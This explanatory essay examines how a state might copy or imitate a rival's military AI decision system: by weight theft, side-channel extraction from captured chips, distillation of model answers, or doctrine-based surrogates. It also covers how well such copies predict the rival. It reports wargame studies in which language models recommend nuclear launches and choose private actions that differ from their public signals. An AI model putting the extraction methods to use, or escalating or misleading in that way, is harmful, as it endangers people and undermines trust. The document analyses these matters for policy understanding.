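# Strategic stability when one side can simulate the other's decision system

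## What does it mean for one state to simulate another's decision system?

One state simulates another's decision system when it runs a copy or an imitation of the AI that helps its rival choose military actions, and observes how it responds to an imagined crisis. Suppose that state A has obtained the model that planners in state B use in crises, and runs it on computers with no outside connection. A wants to blockade an island that B has promised to defend. A's planners describe a blockade to the model and note what it recommends to B's commanders. They then run it again with different details, such as coast guard cutters in place of warships, a week's notice, or an exemption for food. After trying a hundred versions, they have three for which the model recommends a diplomatic protest and no use of force. A then carries out one of those three.

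This case supports two opposite conclusions. One is that prediction has prevented a miscalculation. States sometimes stumble into war because one of them misjudges what the other will fight for, and A now knows of ninety-seven blockades that would probably have led to shooting. The other is that the copy has exposed B. B's promise used to deter every kind of blockade because A could not tell which ones B would tolerate. The copy showed A the gap in that promise, and B does not know why A chose the plan it did.

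A state's decision system consists of the AI models, data feeds, rules and human approvals that together produce its military choices. A rival might copy one part and have to guess at the rest. There is no public evidence that any state has a working copy of a rival's strategic decision system, so the arguments rest on game theory, historical parallels and experiments with AI models.

### Deterrence, stability and some game theory

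Deterrence means discouraging a rival from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. An example with invented numbers shows how a copy of B's decision system affects deterrence. Suppose a blockade is worth 10 to A if B doesn't oppose it and −40 if B resists by force. If A thinks B will resist with probability p, the blockade's expected value is 10(1 − p) − 40p, or 10 − 50p, so A won't blockade if p is above 0.2.

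Let the true figure be 30%, and let A know it. A is deterred, although B would have backed down in seven crises out of ten. Now give A a perfect copy, which reveals in each crisis whether B will resist. A blockades in exactly those seven cases. No fighting follows, but B has lost the protection that A's uncertainty gave it. With a true figure of 10% the result is different. Without a copy A blockades every time, and one blockade in ten ends in fighting; with a copy A holds back in that one case. So the same copy undoes deterrence at 30% and prevents a war at 10%. (The sums assume that B does nothing about being simulated, which is a large assumption.)

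Nuclear powers deter each other by threatening retaliation. A second strike is a nuclear attack by a state that has already suffered one, and the threat of it is credible only if enough of that state's weapons would survive. States put weapons on submarines and mobile launchers for this reason. A state that has lost its airfields, for example, can still fire from the sea.

Strategic stability is a situation in which no rival gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build arms in peacetime. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) uses the term slightly differently, for a balance in which two states that both wish to avoid war feel no pressure to strike preemptively, even in a crisis. War can still happen under this definition, but only if at least one state wants it. Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns the incentive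 to strike first once a crisis has begun. It is low when two states keep all their missiles in the open, because whichever fires first can destroy the other's missiles on the ground.

Horowitz also argues that the more confidence a state has in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in its nuclear forces in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. Horowitz acknowledges that the evidence is thin because militaries have barely begun to use AI. If the argument is right, the states that automate most, and so give a rival the most to simulate, would tend to be the ones that already fear a first strike.

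In a simple game, a convoy must reach the island by a northern or a southern channel, and the blockading fleet can patrol only one. A *best response* is the action that serves a player best given what the other player does, so the fleet's best response to a convoy that always sails north is to patrol north. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone, as when everyone in a country drives on the right. The convoy game has no equilibrium in fixed choices, because one side would always want to switch channels. It has one in *mixed strategies*, which are rules that choose among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If each side tosses a fair coin, the convoy gets through half the time and neither side can improve its odds by changing alone.

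*Commitment* means fixing a strategy first, in view of the other player, who must then respond to it. Troops who burn the bridge behind them commit themselves to fighting, and an attacker who sees the smoke must plan for defenders who cannot retreat. When the first player chooses a strategy by anticipating the other's best response, game theorists call the outcome a commitment equilibrium, or Stackelberg equilibrium.

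### Four distinctions that change the answer

Much depends on whether A has a copy of B's model or a surrogate. A copy has the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. A surrogate is a different model that A has built to behave like B's, for instance by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A surrogate may match B's model on everyday questions but diverge on rare ones, such as those raised by a serious crisis. If A had used a surrogate in the blockade case, the three versions that appeared safe might have appeared so only because the surrogate imitated B's model incorrectly.

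It also matters whether the simulation reveals B's exact action, including the result of any random draw (*pure-strategy simulation*), or only the probability of each action (*mixed-strategy simulation*). Language models usually generate text by a series of random draws. Someone with the weights can estimate how often each recommendation will come up, but also needs the exact input and the random numbers to know which one will come up this time. In the convoy game, a fleet that learns only that the convoy tosses a fair coin still intercepts half the sailings, while one that learns how the coin landed intercepts all of them. Knowing only the probabilities helps the fleet if the convoy favors one route. If the convoy sails north 70% of the time, for example, the fleet can patrol north and intercept 70% of sailings.

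It also matters who can simulate whom. If only A can, A adapts its plans to B, while B plans without being able to simulate A. If both can, A's forecast of B has to account for what B has learned by simulating A, and B's forecast has to account for what A has learned, and so on without end. Game theorists can avoid this regress by using program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's before acting.

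Finally, B may or may not know that A has a copy of its decision system. While the copy is secret, B keeps trusting a system that A has already rehearsed against. If B suspects a copy exists, it can change the model, add randomness or give people more of the decision, which makes A's rehearsals less useful. But B might sometimes want A to have a copy. If B really would fight for the island and A doubts it, running the copy could convince A more than B's public statements would.

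### What there is to simulate in late 2026

The United States has published the most about its plans. In a memorandum of January 9, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force through seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Three of them are relevant to simulation. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for battle management and decision support. This work ranges from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation so that American forces stay ahead of adversaries who use AI. Project Grant is meant to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results".

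The website of CDAO, the Department's AI office, repeats that one sentence about Project Grant without adding to it. A natural inference is that the Department wants to apply pressure to a rival and measure the reaction, which would require some model of how the rival reacts. But neither that sentence nor the equally brief description of Ender's Foundry mentions a copy of anyone's decision system.

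Agent Network is further along. The Department of War announced in a June 2026 release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, that it had launched the system with the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Agent Network builds on Palantir software that also underlies the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's existing platform for combining sensor data. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reported continuing concerns about the power of such agents and who governs them. According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the Pentagon renamed the AI office the "Super Intelligence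 Office" in November but continued its programs.

Two orders in the January memorandum would matter to anyone trying to simulate the American system. One directs the Department of War to put the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release, and the other directs it to give its three million personnel access to leading American models at every level of classification. The department's internal portal, GenAI.mil, started with models such as Google's Gemini, and Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that two more arrived in August. A rival can therefore question closely related models through an ordinary subscription. It cannot get the classified data or the surrounding military software that way, and each new release makes the rival's earlier findings less reliable.

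The best public evidence on China comes from military procurement requests. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find the requests in a larger body of procurement documents, and had a language model translate them. They then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals.

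Many of the PLA's requests were for decision-support systems, software that gathers information and proposes courses of action. One was for a tool to tabulate the time, place and circumstances of certain types of events and predict where they would lead. At least one was for help for operational commanders in planning a response to "major international and domestic events". Another was for several large AI models that would work together on video, images, speech and text from news and government sources. For tactical use, the PLA asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. It also asked for simulators of human behavior, including a platform for modeling how influence campaigns spread through online networks.

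These requests show what the PLA wanted to buy rather than what it fields. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues take as a sign of experiment and prototyping. Classified projects are missing, and the researchers did not count requests by type because many were too vague or covered several tasks. The strategic tools were to draw heavily on open sources such as news, social media and business data. A foreign state can collect much of the same material, so it could approximate the system's inputs even without the model. Because of this reliance on open data, Probasco and colleagues also warn that older methods of signaling and crisis management may work less well if AI interprets world events for Chinese leaders.

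### What people still decide

The Pentagon says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders make every decision. A perfect copy of its models and data would thus show a rival the options an American commander is about to see, but not which one the commander will choose. How much this protects the commander depends on how freely the commander chooses. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* raises the concern that AI-enabled warfare will shorten the time for judgment and leave commanders picking from menus generated by algorithms. If an officer has two minutes and nearly always takes the top item, a rival that can simulate the software can nearly always predict the officer's choice too. The risk may be greater in China, where the PLA, according to Probasco and colleagues, sees decision-support systems as a way to make up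 for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps.

The use of nuclear weapons is the one decision that governments have publicly reserved for people. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House (Reuters, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, 2024). This was a notable step for Beijing, which two months earlier had declined to sign a more broadly worded, non-binding declaration in Seoul (AFP, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons*, 2024).

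The Seoul text called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, a commitment the United States, Britain and France had already made in 2022. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so it allows an AI to assess warnings of an attack or rank the possible replies. That is exactly the kind of AI a rival would want to copy. Even the broader Seoul wording is open to interpretation. The Modern War Institute at West Point cites the Stanford scholar Herbert Lin, who finds it often unclear whether a "human in the loop" pledge extends to the assessment of early-warning information.

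Other nuclear powers have made pledges of varying strength on human control. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs, and India and Pakistan have endorsed human control. But Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system for passing launch authority down the chain of command if an attack cuts off the leadership. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. North Korea declared in 2022 that an attack endangering its nuclear command would trigger a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately".

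The Lima statement is still a political commitment, but it has no enforcement mechanism. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, lists it among both countries' commitments. The Trump administration restated the American policy in May 2026, in the broader form that includes "informing" the president's decision. But the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to enforce the principle. Formal arms control offers little support, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026).

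Donald Trump and Xi agreed in September on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but the eight outcomes listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) include no pledge on nuclear control. After the two met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), did not mention nuclear weapons. On its face, this agreement is broader than the Lima statement, since it would cover a conventional blockade. Neither government has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep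 humans in charge of military AI* (2026). A commander who approves the first option an AI lists might well count as involved.

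## How could a state obtain a copy or a close imitation?

State A could steal B's model, recover it from captured equipment, start from the commercial model it was built on, train an imitation on the answers B's model gives, or build a stand-in from B's doctrine and past behavior. The routes later in this list are generally easier but give a less faithful result.

Even a stolen copy of the model's weights is only part of B's decision system. B's planners would probably *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on their own material, such as war plans and exercise reports. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a thief who takes them gets its effects too. But whenever someone uses the model, the surrounding software also sends it a prompt, which might contain standing instructions, the latest intelligence and B's rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may shoot). The contents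 of the prompt are stored elsewhere, so a thief who takes only the weights doesn't get them.

### Stealing the weights

A model's weights are stored in files, so a thief who copies the files has the model itself. Files stolen from B's military network would include the fine-tuning, but files stolen from the company that supplied the model might contain only the commercial version.

Even with an exact copy of B's model, A would still have to guess the prompt. In the blockade case, the model might recommend a protest if the rules of engagement forbid firing first, and force if they allow it, so A could get the wrong answer by assuming the wrong rules. A could partly get around this by running the model under every set of rules it thinks plausible. If the recommendation never changes, A doesn't need to know which rules B uses.

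The copying campaigns that the American government publicized in 2026 targeted models' answers, not their weights, so they provide little evidence about whether a state could steal a military model's weights or has already done so.

### Recovering a model from captured equipment

A weapon that runs its own AI carries the model onto the battlefield, where the other side may recover it if the weapon fails to explode. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of New York Times reporting, Ukrainian experts who examined the wreckage of this and similar drones concluded that the drones chose their final targets without an operator. The drones had cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars each, but no antennas for receiving orders.

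The minicomputer in the July 6 drone had no encryption, so the experts could look through the terrain images that helped it stay on course. They said its code showed what kinds of targets it could recognize and attack. They believe an operator sends the drone toward a place such as a gas station, and the drone then picks out the propane tanks. The Insider reported that this drone missed because it failed to get around a nearby building. In August, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reported that the same type of module had been found in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71 Monochrome. The agency said only that the module may indicate the use of AI.

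Experts might be able to copy the targeting model from an unencrypted module and run it themselves, though neither Meduza nor The Insider reported that Ukraine had done this. They could then find out what the drone mistakes for a propane tank, but not why a Russian commander chose Zaporizhzhia or how Russia would respond to a Ukrainian strike on a refinery. A model that advises on such questions doesn't need to be aboard a drone and would more likely run in a data center, far from the front. Capture can therefore provide a very faithful copy, but only of a part of the decision system that reveals little about strategy.

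If the designers have encrypted the model, whoever captures the device can still try to measure what the chip emits while it runs. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recorded the electromagnetic signal from Google's Edge TPU, an AI chip for small devices, as it ran a model. A neural network processes data in layers, and each layer leaves its own pattern in the signal. The researchers ran known layers on the same hardware and looked for the closest match, one layer at a time.

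Each layer had 5,530 possible configurations, and identifying the right one took about three hours. The team tested 18 vision models with between 28 and 242 layers, so identifying every layer of the largest would take about a month. On average the method was 99.91% accurate. In one of its few mistakes, it read a layer of 965 nodes as having 963.

The 99.91% refers to the model's design, meaning the type, size and settings of its layers. Kurian and colleagues list as a limitation that their attack does not recover the weights, and without those a thief has an untrained network. The university's press release, *Researchers demonstrate new technique for stealing AI models* (Shipman, 2024), made the result sound stronger, quoting one of the researchers as saying that they had recreated the working model or "a very close surrogate". But two networks with the same design can do completely different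 things, depending on their training.

Recovering the weights from a chip's emissions is much harder. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated an attacker who records a chip's power consumption without measurement error. The attacker needed fewer than ten recordings to recover the key of AES, a standard cipher, but 5,000 to build a working approximation of an eight-layer image model and 20,000 for one with 11 layers. For a model with 21 layers, 200,000 recordings were not enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million.

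Recovering the exact weights is difficult partly because computers round numbers as they add them, so different weights can produce the same signal. The data also vary less in deeper layers, which gives the attacker less to compare. Qaiss and colleagues found that recovering an approximate model takes far fewer recordings, and for ordinary inputs an approximation may be good enough. But they describe full recovery under realistic conditions as an open challenge, and modern models are usually much larger than the ones they tested. For now, an attacker can therefore learn the most from captured hardware that is unencrypted.

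### Starting from the same commercial model

If B has built its system on a public model, A already has part of what it needs to copy it. China's military is more exposed to this than America's. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, explains that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The PLA also buys from these labs. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes three years of procurement documents that include requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. When the PLA builds a tool on one of the open models, American analysts can download the same starting weights without having to steal them.

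The commercial models on GenAI.mil are mostly closed, so a foreign analyst can't download them. But the US military and its contractors have also shown significant interest in OpenAI's open-weight models, according to CSET's *The AI arms race's sneakiest tactic* (2026).

Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argued that adversaries don't need to breach the Pentagon's systems, because they can extract the logic of the public models those systems are built on. Elbaum was worried about China catching up in capability, and the argument applies only partly to prediction. A Chinese analyst with access to Gemini can ask it about a thousand naval blockades and learn its general tendencies, such as whether it recommends negotiation before force, but not how American rules of engagement would change its advice.

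How much the public version lacks depends largely on the fine-tuning. If B's planners taught the model only military abbreviations and the format of a staff report, the public version might predict the model's advice quite well. If they trained it on their own generals' decisions in hundreds of exercises, the public version could be a poor guide. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to get new models before the public does and to keep refining them with fresh data from the field. This is meant to preserve America's lead, but it would also make the public models less useful for simulating the military ones.

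### Imitating a model from its answers

Distillation trains a "student" model on a large number of answers from a "teacher" model and does not require access to the teacher's weights. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student can learn to imitate the steps as well as the conclusions.

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). According to the agencies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies reported that the firms used proxies to get around regional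 restrictions and spread their requests over several providers so that no single one would see the whole pattern. China rejects such accusations, and Moonshot has denied building its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

Chinese military researchers have also used the technique, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). The full story, republished by Aaj TV as *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), describes several cases. PLA Unit 96941 had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries, so that the unit could process sensitive code without sending it abroad. Researchers at the North University of China used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media. Others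 used distillation to shrink vision models to fit on drones and other tactical hardware.

Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, analyzed more than 60 of the papers. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reports that in the study of code summaries, the PLA researchers found no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. The match is close, but the task was narrow and the teacher was an old model. Cheung cautions that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish such work, so the papers show the least that Chinese researchers can do now.

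Cheung describes another paper that is closer to what A would want. Researchers from two PLA universities and an undisclosed PLA unit distilled several models into a stand-in for a closed model, then built tools to attack the stand-in. A state that simulates a rival would likewise build a surrogate, practice on it, and use the results against the original. Cheung's description doesn't suggest, however, that the target was a foreign military system. The PLA also sees the danger to its own models. In January, according to Aaj TV, researchers at its Army Engineering University published a paper on how an outsider could copy a model's abilities without access to its parameters, and proposed ways to mask the information that could be learned from its answers.

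These campaigns show that a determined copier can get an enormous number of answers from a model even when its owner is trying to prevent it. The same methods could be used to ask millions of questions about blockades instead of programming. But the firms wanted capability. The skills that the NSA, CISA and FBI list include mathematics, software engineering, legal work and customer service. Moonshot would benefit from a student model that solves more math problems than its teacher, but a surrogate that reasons better than B's model would fail an intelligence service, which needs it to make the same mistakes. If B's model would misread a naval exercise as the start of an invasion, A's surrogate has to misread it too.

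Combining sources, as the firms did, would also be wrong for a state trying to imitate one particular system. Moonshot drew on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which makes sense for a company that wants the best of each, but there is no particular reason to expect the resulting model to behave like any one of them in a crisis.

The biggest obstacle is access to B's system. A can distill the commercial model underneath it, because AI companies sell access to their models to the public. To distill the fine-tuned version, A would need either a way to query it on B's closed network or a large collection of B's prompts and the system's answers. An insider might supply some of those prompts and answers, though probably far fewer than the millions of exchanges in the Chinese campaigns.

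Some evidence suggests that distillation passes on more than the copier intends. Cheung cites a study led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who removed several Chinese models' learned identity and looked for signs of foreign origin. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then gave answers identifying itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 gave answers naming OpenAI as its creator. A model can also learn such answers from chatbot conversations posted online. Other traits may be lost. Anthropic told Reuters that distilled models may not keep the original's safety safeguards. If those safeguards make B's model less likely to recommend force, a surrogate without them would make B look more aggressive than it is.

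### Building a model from doctrine and past behavior

Even without access to B's model or anything related to it, A can build a model of B. It could give a general-purpose language model B's military manuals, its leaders' speeches, and accounts of its exercises and past crises, and ask the model to decide as B's high command would. This automates the war game in which officers play the enemy. The PLA's requests for software to forecast events and simulate human behavior suggest an interest in such tools, but they are not evidence of a working model of any particular rival.

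A model built this way has an advantage over stolen weights, which predict only the AI's advice, because it can be designed to predict B's final decision, including the judgment of the people who approve or reject that advice. Its weakness is that it isn't based on B's actual AI. Two language models given the same manual may give different answers about whether a blockade calls for force, and A wouldn't know which of them B's AI resembles.

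The source material also has problems. States write some of their doctrine for foreign readers and may exaggerate their resolve in it. Serious crises are rare, and B handled most of its past ones before it had AI advisers. A's analysts also choose which documents to include. If they already believe that B is bluffing about the island, their choices may well produce a model that bluffs.

A would probably combine several routes. It could download B's commercial base model, fine-tune it on B's published doctrine, and correct it with whatever prompts and answers its spies had obtained. The result would probably be a better imitation than a model built from doctrine alone, but A would have too few of the real system's answers to measure how much better.

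## How well would the copy predict the real system?

Suppose A has stolen the exact weights of B's model. A's planners can now describe a blockade to the model and see what it recommends. They still don't know what B will do, because B's model will run at a later date, on different machines and with different information, and B's commanders may reject its advice.

### Why identical weights can give different decisions

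The inputs to B's model will be reports from B's own radars, satellites and spies, and A has to guess what those reports will contain. If one of B's radar operators mistakes a supply ship for a destroyer, B's model will respond as if A had sent a destroyer.

B's standing instructions can matter just as much, including some that look harmless. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a crisis against a rival that could not retaliate. In one scenario, where the state was already winning and had no need to strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when an English prompt told it to reason in English. It launched in 37% when the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese, and in 40% with no instruction about language. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the gap between 93% and the other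 two rates is too large to be luck. Someone who had the right weights but didn't know about the instruction to reason in English could misjudge the risk of a launch by more than 50 percentage points.

Some models are less sensitive. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched at least 83% of the time in every scenario and language that Touchent tried. A would need to know much less about B's instructions to predict one of these models.

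Random sampling causes errors even if A gets every input right. In the blockade case, A tried a hundred versions and found three for which the model recommended only a protest. Suppose B's model actually recommends force 97% of the time for all hundred versions. If A runs each version once, it will still see about three protests by luck, and it will choose from those three versions. A can catch this mistake by rerunning each of the three a few hundred times, but that only estimates the odds and can't show how the real crisis will go.

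B could turn off random sampling, so that the model always picks the most likely next word. Two machines with the same weights and prompt can still produce different text, because rounding errors depend on the order in which they add numbers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models on 12 set-ups that differed in the type of chip, the number of chips and the number of requests processed together. In one example, "know" was about six percentage points more likely than "have" as the next word on one set-up, but 0.01 points less likely on another. Once one word differs, all the text after it can differ too. One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition math problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups.

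*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same effect when a server processes a prompt in a batch with other requests instead of alone. To reproduce B's output exactly, A might therefore need to know which other requests B's server was processing at the time. B can remove most of this variation. Yuan and colleagues nearly eliminated it by using more precise arithmetic, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes software that makes repeated outputs identical to the last bit. Even when the wording of the model's reasoning changes, its advice will often stay the same, so numerical variation matters mainly when the model is almost evenly split between protest and force.

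The copy also goes out of date, and quickly if B follows something like the Pentagon's 30-day rule for adopting new models. How much a new version will differ is hard to predict, but even closely related models can behave very differently. In Touchent's scenario where the two sides were level, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when prompted in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 launched in 33% of runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 93%.

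Commanders may also reject the model's recommendation. If the copy predicts the recommendation correctly 95% of the time, and commanders follow it 80% of the time, A will predict B's action correctly only about 76% of the time, unless A also knows when commanders tend to disagree.

### How errors add up over a crisis

A crisis usually involves a series of decisions. If the copy has a 95% chance of predicting each of B's moves correctly and its errors are independent, the chance that it predicts ten moves in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% accuracy per move, the chance is about 90%, and at 80% it is about 11%.

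Real errors probably wouldn't be independent. Suppose the copy is perfect except that in one crisis out of twenty, B adds an instruction that A doesn't know about, and the copy then gets every move wrong. The copy is still right about 95% of all moves, but now it is right about all ten moves in 95% of crises, because all the errors fall in the other 5%. Errors can also cause more errors, because if A is wrong about B's third move, the rest of its rehearsal is about a situation that won't occur.

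If A has time between moves and a way to stop, it can update the copy after each real move and predict only the next one, instead of predicting all ten at the start. The 60% figure therefore matters most for plans that are hard to abandon halfway, such as landing troops on the island.

### How much answers vary when the crisis stays the same

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) let five models answer in their own words and compared the meaning of the answers. Each model's advice on the same crisis varied substantially from one answer to the next. The answers became more consistent when the researchers continued the story with a specific incident and asked how to respond, probably because an incident leaves fewer sensible options than an open-ended crisis.

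Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger, multiple-choice experiment in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They varied which state the model was advising, added sentences to some versions to raise the pressure, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose among five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons.

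A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the crisis questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the questions, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Some of this disagreement may come from the order of the options, which the researchers shuffled each time. They also used a fair amount of random sampling, which a military could reduce if it wanted steadier advice.

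Inconsistency of this kind makes a short rehearsal misleading. If a model recommends a protest 80% of the time, there is a 33% chance that five runs will all recommend a protest, and A might conclude that the model never recommends force.

### Forecasting a rival in simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, measured how well AI models forecast one another without a copy. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000.

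Forecasts fell within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66% of the time for Claude, 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. That margin is wide enough to count a forecast of limited sanctions (20 points) as close when the opponent launched limited air strikes (60), but it is stricter for the nuclear options, most of which are at least 100 points apart. GPT-5.2 tended to predict too much restraint, and 11% of its forecasts were at least 200 points too low.

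No model could run its opponent before moving, so these figures suggest what A might achieve by studying B's past behavior. A copy should do better, but the experiment can't show by how much. A model playing against itself came closest to having a copy of its opponent, but Payne's accuracy figures pool those games with the others, and one such game per model would be too few to show how much a copy helps.

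The worst forecasts came when a deadline changed how a model played. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time to the other models. Its median peak escalation was 175, the score for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline, its median was 900 and it won 75% of the time. In one of these games, Gemini predicted a conventional mobilization because GPT-5.2 had a record of doing less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, and the simulation's random accident rule turned them into all-out nuclear war. A copy of GPT-5.2 might have revealed the planned strikes if Gemini had included the deadline in its rehearsal. No copy could have predicted the accident, and real forces also have accidents when they misunderstand orders or their equipment fails.

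The goal a model receives can matter as much as a deadline. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson 2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described a wargame in which AI players led Red and Blue, nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When Red was given new tactical nuclear weapons, they again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. When League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

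League and Dawson ran each case only a few times. They also let the players write their own moves, whereas Payne offered a menu, so they can't say which difference explains why their first two cases were calmer than Payne's games. But if goals do have such a large effect, A needs to know what B's leaders have told their model to achieve. A can't learn that from the weights, so it still faces the old problem of discovering a rival's intentions.

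Running one model a thousand times measures that model precisely but repeats its biases every time. This is a problem for researchers who use AI to study how people would fight a war. It isn't a problem for A if A has an exact copy of B's system, since the biases of B's model are part of what A wants to measure. If A has only a surrogate, or has the right weights but the wrong instructions, its results would precisely describe the wrong system.

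### Surrogates of models and governments

An experiment with AI agents shows how a surrogate can fail on unfamiliar cases. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) tested a simple statistical surrogate for a language model whose agents adjusted their positions in response to one another. The surrogate correctly predicted that an agent would stay put when the others were arranged symmetrically. But in the less regular arrangements that arose once the agents interacted, it predicted that agents would stay put when they in fact moved. The researchers found the error and revised the surrogate because they could compare it with the original, a comparison A could seldom make.

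Imitating a whole government is harder still. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University tested how well an off-the-shelf AI could play Russia (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). Fifteen defense attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played five turns against ChatGPT 4.0. The simulated crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, with a Northern Fleet escort. The organizers gave the AI a list of Russian priorities, weights for the influence of different institutions, and a penalty for escalation based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

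The attachés and four outside experts on Russia recognized much of what the AI did. It kept up pressure just below open conflict and combined military, legal, economic and media measures. When Norway tried to board the platform, for example, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. It also ordered underwater operations that Russia could deny. These moves split the NATO players between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument.

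But the simulated Russia was too calm. It never made a nuclear threat, contacted another leader privately or reacted out of proportion, and the experts said that the real Kremlin is more volatile and takes more risks. Its pressure also seemed at times to follow a set course regardless of what NATO did. Every plan worked without the supply problems, corruption and distorted reports that hamper real Russian operations. The simulated Russia also made factual mistakes, such as offering better terms on liquefied natural gas exports to Poland, which buys none from Russia.

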